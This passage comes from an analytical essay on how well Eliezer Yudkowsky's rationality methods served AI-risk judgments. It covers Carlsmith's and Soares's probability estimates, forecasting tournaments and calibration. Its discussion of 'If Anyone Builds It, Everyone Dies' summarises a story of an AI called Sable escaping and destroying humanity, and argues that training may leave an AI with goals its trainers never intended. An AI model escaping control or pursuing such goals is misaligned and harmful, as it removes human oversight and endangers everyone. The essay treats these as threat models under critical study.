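A candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and the chance of passing each later stage is about 90%. Multiplying by 50% at every stage ignores the evidence from earlier successes that the candidate is strong.

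People may also be reluctant to give high probabilities. If six steps are each 95% likely given the ones before, the chance of all six is about 74%, but a cautious person who gives each step 85% will estimate 38%. A list of steps may also leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

Carlsmith avoided some of these problems. He estimated each premise's probability assuming the earlier premises were true, so multiplying the probabilities is correct. He was also estimating one kind of catastrophe before a certain date, so other routes to disaster would add to the total risk without making his figure wrong. It is harder to know whether he fully imagined a world in which people had already failed at several stages. His result is also very sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of his first five probabilities would raise it to 12%, and subtracting ten would lower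 it to 1.8%. In his review of the report, Nate Soares used the same premises and arrived at 77% or more, mostly because he was much more confident that safe systems would be harder to build and that humanity would lose control.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage is useful for finding where two people disagree, but much less useful for deciding who is right. Soares has also argued that survival, rather than disaster, requires many things to go well. If you split disaster into six stages at 50% each, survival looks 98% likely, but if you split survival the same way, disaster looks 98% likely. Both calculations can't be right, so the number of stages someone lists is not evidence by itself.

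Yudkowsky's own warning about reassuring stories has the same weakness. If the UN commission in his example developed nanotechnology first and stopped it from spreading, it would probably be good at building the shield too. Anyone who multiplied separate guesses for the three steps would underestimate the commission's chance of success, which is the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Easy calls

The institute sometimes made its case without putting bias first. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with I. J. Good's 1965 idea of self-improving machines.

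Yudkowsky and Soares also start with AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between hard and easy predictions about the future rather than multiplying premises, and they decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. You can't predict the moves of a chess program that is far better than you, but you can predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2006 about a friend driving him to the airport through a city he didn't know. He couldn't predict any of the turns, but he knew they would end up at the airport.

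This works for the friend because Yudkowsky knew where the friend wanted to go. For AI, someone has to show that its goals would be bad for us, and the book argues for this mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to behave in a certain way won't reliably make it want what its trainers intended. The analogy shows that training can fail in this way but not how often, and engineers can test and correct a system during training in ways that evolution could not. The book's title is justified only if nothing like current methods would work, which is a stronger claim.

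*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also tells a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. The book says that events wouldn't follow this exact course, which is the right caveat for such a detailed story. But the bias chapter's warning still applies, because the story may make the conclusion more believable to readers even though one imagined route is very little evidence for it.

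In his 2006 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky compared some early researchers to alchemists because they believed that a neural network trained by backpropagation, a method of correcting its errors layer by layer, would be intelligent. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained this way. In 2025 he and Soares still call the field alchemy, but now because its methods work and nobody fully understands why. He had also described this danger in 2006, when he imagined researchers who built an intelligent program from working pieces without understanding the whole, and wrongly expected it to be friendly.

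### Explaining opponents or answering them

Someone who learns why people misjudge AI before learning the case for AI risk may come to treat every objection as a sign of bias. The AI chapter gives some grounds for this worry. Yudkowsky wondered why AI researchers so rarely discussed safety and suggested that decades of broken promises had made human-level AI a taboo subject, though he admitted that he was speculating. But a researcher might have kept quiet because human-level AI seemed too distant for anyone to do useful work on its safety, and the existence of a taboo wouldn't show that this reason was wrong. Yudkowsky did argue against it, saying that nobody can add safety to a finished design at the last moment, so the work has to start years earlier.

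A LessWrong reader searched the 44 pages of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a particular argument and complained of finding nothing much like it. The closest passage was about the lack of statistics on AI disasters. That passage explains why nobody can confidently dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

Yudkowsky had already answered the general criticism in the bias chapter with his rule about dealing with the facts first. He added that every true idea you find uncomfortable will resemble some bias. This point applies to his critics' arguments as well as his own, because people can dismiss a warning about AI as a taste for drama, as Hibbard did, just as easily as a reassurance as wishful thinking.

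Yudkowsky has sometimes followed this rule by asking opponents which step they reject. When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted the danger, Yudkowsky gave him a list of statements and asked which ones he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but thought Hanson had won the debate about sudden jumps. This let them see where they differed without having to guess at each other's motives.

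In another exchange, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed how hard it would be to make AI safe. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky explained that when people think the problem is fairly easy, he looks for a step in their plan that they haven't realised is difficult. He still assumed that the other person had made a mistake, but he looked for it in the plan. In Ngo's case, the mistake would be assuming that people could trust an AI capable of the hardest safety work before that work was done.

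## Did this way of reasoning make judgments about AI more accurate?

### A forecast that ran until 2025

In 2006, Yudkowsky dismissed one of his own earlier forecasts as gibberish. It had given a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. He objected that he'd had no basis for such a narrow range of dates, and he no longer knew where he had got the numbers. The period had hardly begun, so it was too early to tell whether the dates were wrong.

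That period is now over, but whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as AI. By July 2025 AI systems could write essays and software and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If those systems count, the forecast was right, although 2018 was too early. But Yudkowsky had wanted to build a mind that would improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and nobody had done that by the end of 2025.

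*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, also uses a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of short-term predictions) expects it in 2047.

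Even if the forecast was wrong, one miss proves little. A well-calibrated person who says "90%" is wrong one time in ten. Yudkowsky gave the miss a 10% chance, so it would favor someone who had given it 50% by a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1.

Other people have also made poor forecasts about AI, with much more evidence available. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the researchers' median estimate.

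### Nanotechnology and a basement

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, collected more of Yudkowsky's predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought some readers were giving his confidence too much weight.

The clearest wrong predictions come from before the turn to rationality. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" by 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. That year the Singularity Institute also announced Flare, a programming language for building the AI. It expected Flare to solve problems that no other language realistically could, but little came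 of the language.

The 2008 debate with Hanson is better evidence of the turn's effects, because by then Yudkowsky had written at length about overconfidence. He told Hanson that he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a small team with some deep insights would write an AI that could reprogram itself and didn't need much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much computing power and knowledge an AI would need. Today's leading systems depend on huge amounts of computing power and data, so Hanson was closer on this point. Hanson was wrong about other things, and had praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

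Yudkowsky's idea that AI would speed up its own development has done better. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. This is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described, but it is happening in a large company instead of a basement and has not yet produced the sudden jump he expected.

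One of Yudkowsky's predictions also came true after Garfinkel wrote. By early 2022 he had given at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given 8%. Superforecasters who answered a similar question later that year gave 2.3%. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by about 7 to 1, though he hadn't said that an AI was likely to win gold.

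Some people who learned from this circle have good forecasting records too. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026 on LessWrong. He correctly predicted heavy investment in products built on language models and arguments over whether the models understand anything. He later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

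The turn to rationality seems to have stopped Yudkowsky from naming dates for AI's arrival. But he remained very confident about how it would arrive, and two years after dismissing his old forecast as gibberish, he still imagined AI being built in a basement.

### The price of entry

Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked bad predictions for *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. In a later comment, he wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

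Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with no embarrassing predictions about AI had made no large claims about it. He also said hindsight bias makes it hard to see how much worse other people would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would correct for that and still take the ideas seriously.

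Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. This seems right, and it is compatible with Ngo's main point, because a person can be the first to notice a danger and still judge its size poorly. Someone who has to choose between 5% and 99% should therefore care more about calibration than originality, though originality matters more in deciding what to read.

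### Superforecasters meet AI

In the 2010s the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which thousands of people predicted political and economic events, and he called the most accurate ones superforecasters. They express their beliefs as probabilities, revise them often and have their predictions scored, much as Yudkowsky's essays recommend. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the combined predictions of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

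In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited superforecasters and experts on various dangers to take part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions, and the answers to 38 of these are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. The first three results are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

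| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four questions were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depend on how fast AI was improving, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

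The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, either. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Todd found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd, who had joined the institute's expert panel in 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It got 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

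In its 2026 survey, the institute asked respondents how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

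Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, while the actual result was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test but fairly close on most others. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges those predictions "just right" as of 2023. The large errors are mostly recent, from a period when progress sped up. In such a period, a company leader who always says that AI is about to improve quickly will seem wise even without good judgment.

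These comparisons are also weak evidence about whether training in calibration helps, because nobody assigned people at random to become superforecasters. The experts in the 2022 tournament had closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It took up Yudkowsky's concerns about AI, and many of its members work on AI risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual. They may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they were already inclined to expect a lot from it.

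Even good forecasters disagree about how much AI will change the world. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, expected more change than the institute's superforecasters did.

### Why the skill may not carry over

Tetlock's tournaments mostly asked about the next year or two. The questions had clear answers, and participants soon learned how they had done. Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before, and adjust it for the details of the case. This works well because most things change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend.

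The same habit makes forecasts less accurate when something speeds up. Todd says that in early 2025 he could see a slow older trend and a faster recent one, and he often put his forecast halfway between them. AI stayed on the faster trend. He had also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, from 1:49 to 1:24, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says his forecasts were more accurate once he had corrected both mistakes, which he did by the end of 2025. He could correct them only because the results came in quickly.

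Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's superforecasters also raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. The increase was 0.39 points on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Experts' estimates moved by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Bayesians should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, but they shouldn't expect to be surprised in the same direction every time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year and calls the field "a forecasting anomaly".

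AI forecasters have the same problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Yet according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to the fluid-flow problem that September.

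Alexander also describes AI forecasters as weak on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the economy if a certain party wins an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Anyone choosing a safety policy needs to know what will happen if they adopt it, which is a conditional question.

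Judgments about rare events are even harder to test, because they barely affect a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters and another gives 1 in 10,000. If a disaster doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. That gap is hundreds of times smaller than the one between superforecasters and everyone else, so someone could be wrong about rare disasters by a factor of a hundred and still be a superforecaster. The logarithmic score from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay does little better. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.9999 to 0.99. It would take about 300 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1, and the tournament has resolved only 38 questions of all kinds.

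### Does 5% mean anything?

In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. They spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. One participant said the comment threads were too slow for such complicated subjects, and another had usually forgotten the details by the time anyone replied.

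The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimated probabilities of extinction from AI. They argued that there are no records of similar cases and no well-tested theory to calculate these probabilities from, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. We have reason to trust that judgment only if the person has a good record on similar questions. They therefore preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

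A Bayesian can reply that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that a government values at $100 trillion. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the measure is worth buying when:

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $1 billion

This holds when p is above 1 in 10,000. A government that accepts the other figures and still refuses is acting as if the risk is smaller than that, even if it won't discuss probabilities.

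But the government only needs to know whether p is above or below 1 in 10,000. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 50% should both buy the measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a sensible policy. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 10% and these two people disagree about whether to buy it. Nobody has a forecasting record that could show which of them is right. The tenth in the formula is also a guess, and an error there matters as much as an error in p.

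Ngo and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, had a similar argument under Garfinkel's post. Ngo thought that exact probabilities rarely matter. If Yudkowsky says 90% when he should say 45%, Ngo argued, other uncertainties about where to give money are usually larger than that factor of two. Shah answered with the example of preventing pandemics that could kill everyone. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, this work has only a ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have, but it keeps more than half if the chance is below 50%.

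Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, so it may not be Yudkowsky's view. It corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to 1, and Yudkowsky's chapter on bias cites an experiment in which people who gave those odds were right 87% of the time. That experiment was about common causes of death, so the percentage doesn't transfer to AI. But if we replaced 99.99% with 87%, work on pandemics would keep 13% of its value instead of 0.01%. By the chapter's standards, nobody should abandon other causes because of a figure like 99.99%.

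Ngo proposed instead dividing resources among several people's views of the world and spending each share according to one of those views. This avoids multiplying everything by one person's probability. Shah pointed out that the size of the shares still matters, since cutting someone's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money. Ngo's method requires judging whom to trust instead of estimating the probability of disaster, and that judgment may be easier to make but is no easier to check.

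### Fast and dangerous

None of these scores measure whether anyone is right about the danger. The chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI by 2100)

Test scores and revenue are evidence about the first part. Someone who raises their estimate of that part from 50% to 90%, and leaves the second at 10%, should raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 9%. Faster progress might also raise the second part by leaving less time for safety work. But a forecaster who is right about every benchmark can still be badly wrong about what a powerful AI would do.

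The tournament's results fit this. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so different expectations about the next few years don't explain their disagreement about extinction. Where the two groups made the same predictions, the outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction.

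People's estimates may partly reflect temperament. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons, which knowledge of AI can't easily explain. But they might think that civilisation is fragile, and it would be reasonable to apply that view to all three.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. The arguments for worrying may be good and persuade people who learn them, or worried people may be more likely to look for them. A survey that questions everyone once can't distinguish between these explanations.

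Waiting won't do much to show which group was right either. The superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk implies a 99% chance that humanity will still be here in 2100, and the experts' 6% implies a 94% chance. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio between the two estimates will be about 1.05, so someone who thought them equally credible in 2022 would end the century 51% sure that the superforecasters were right.
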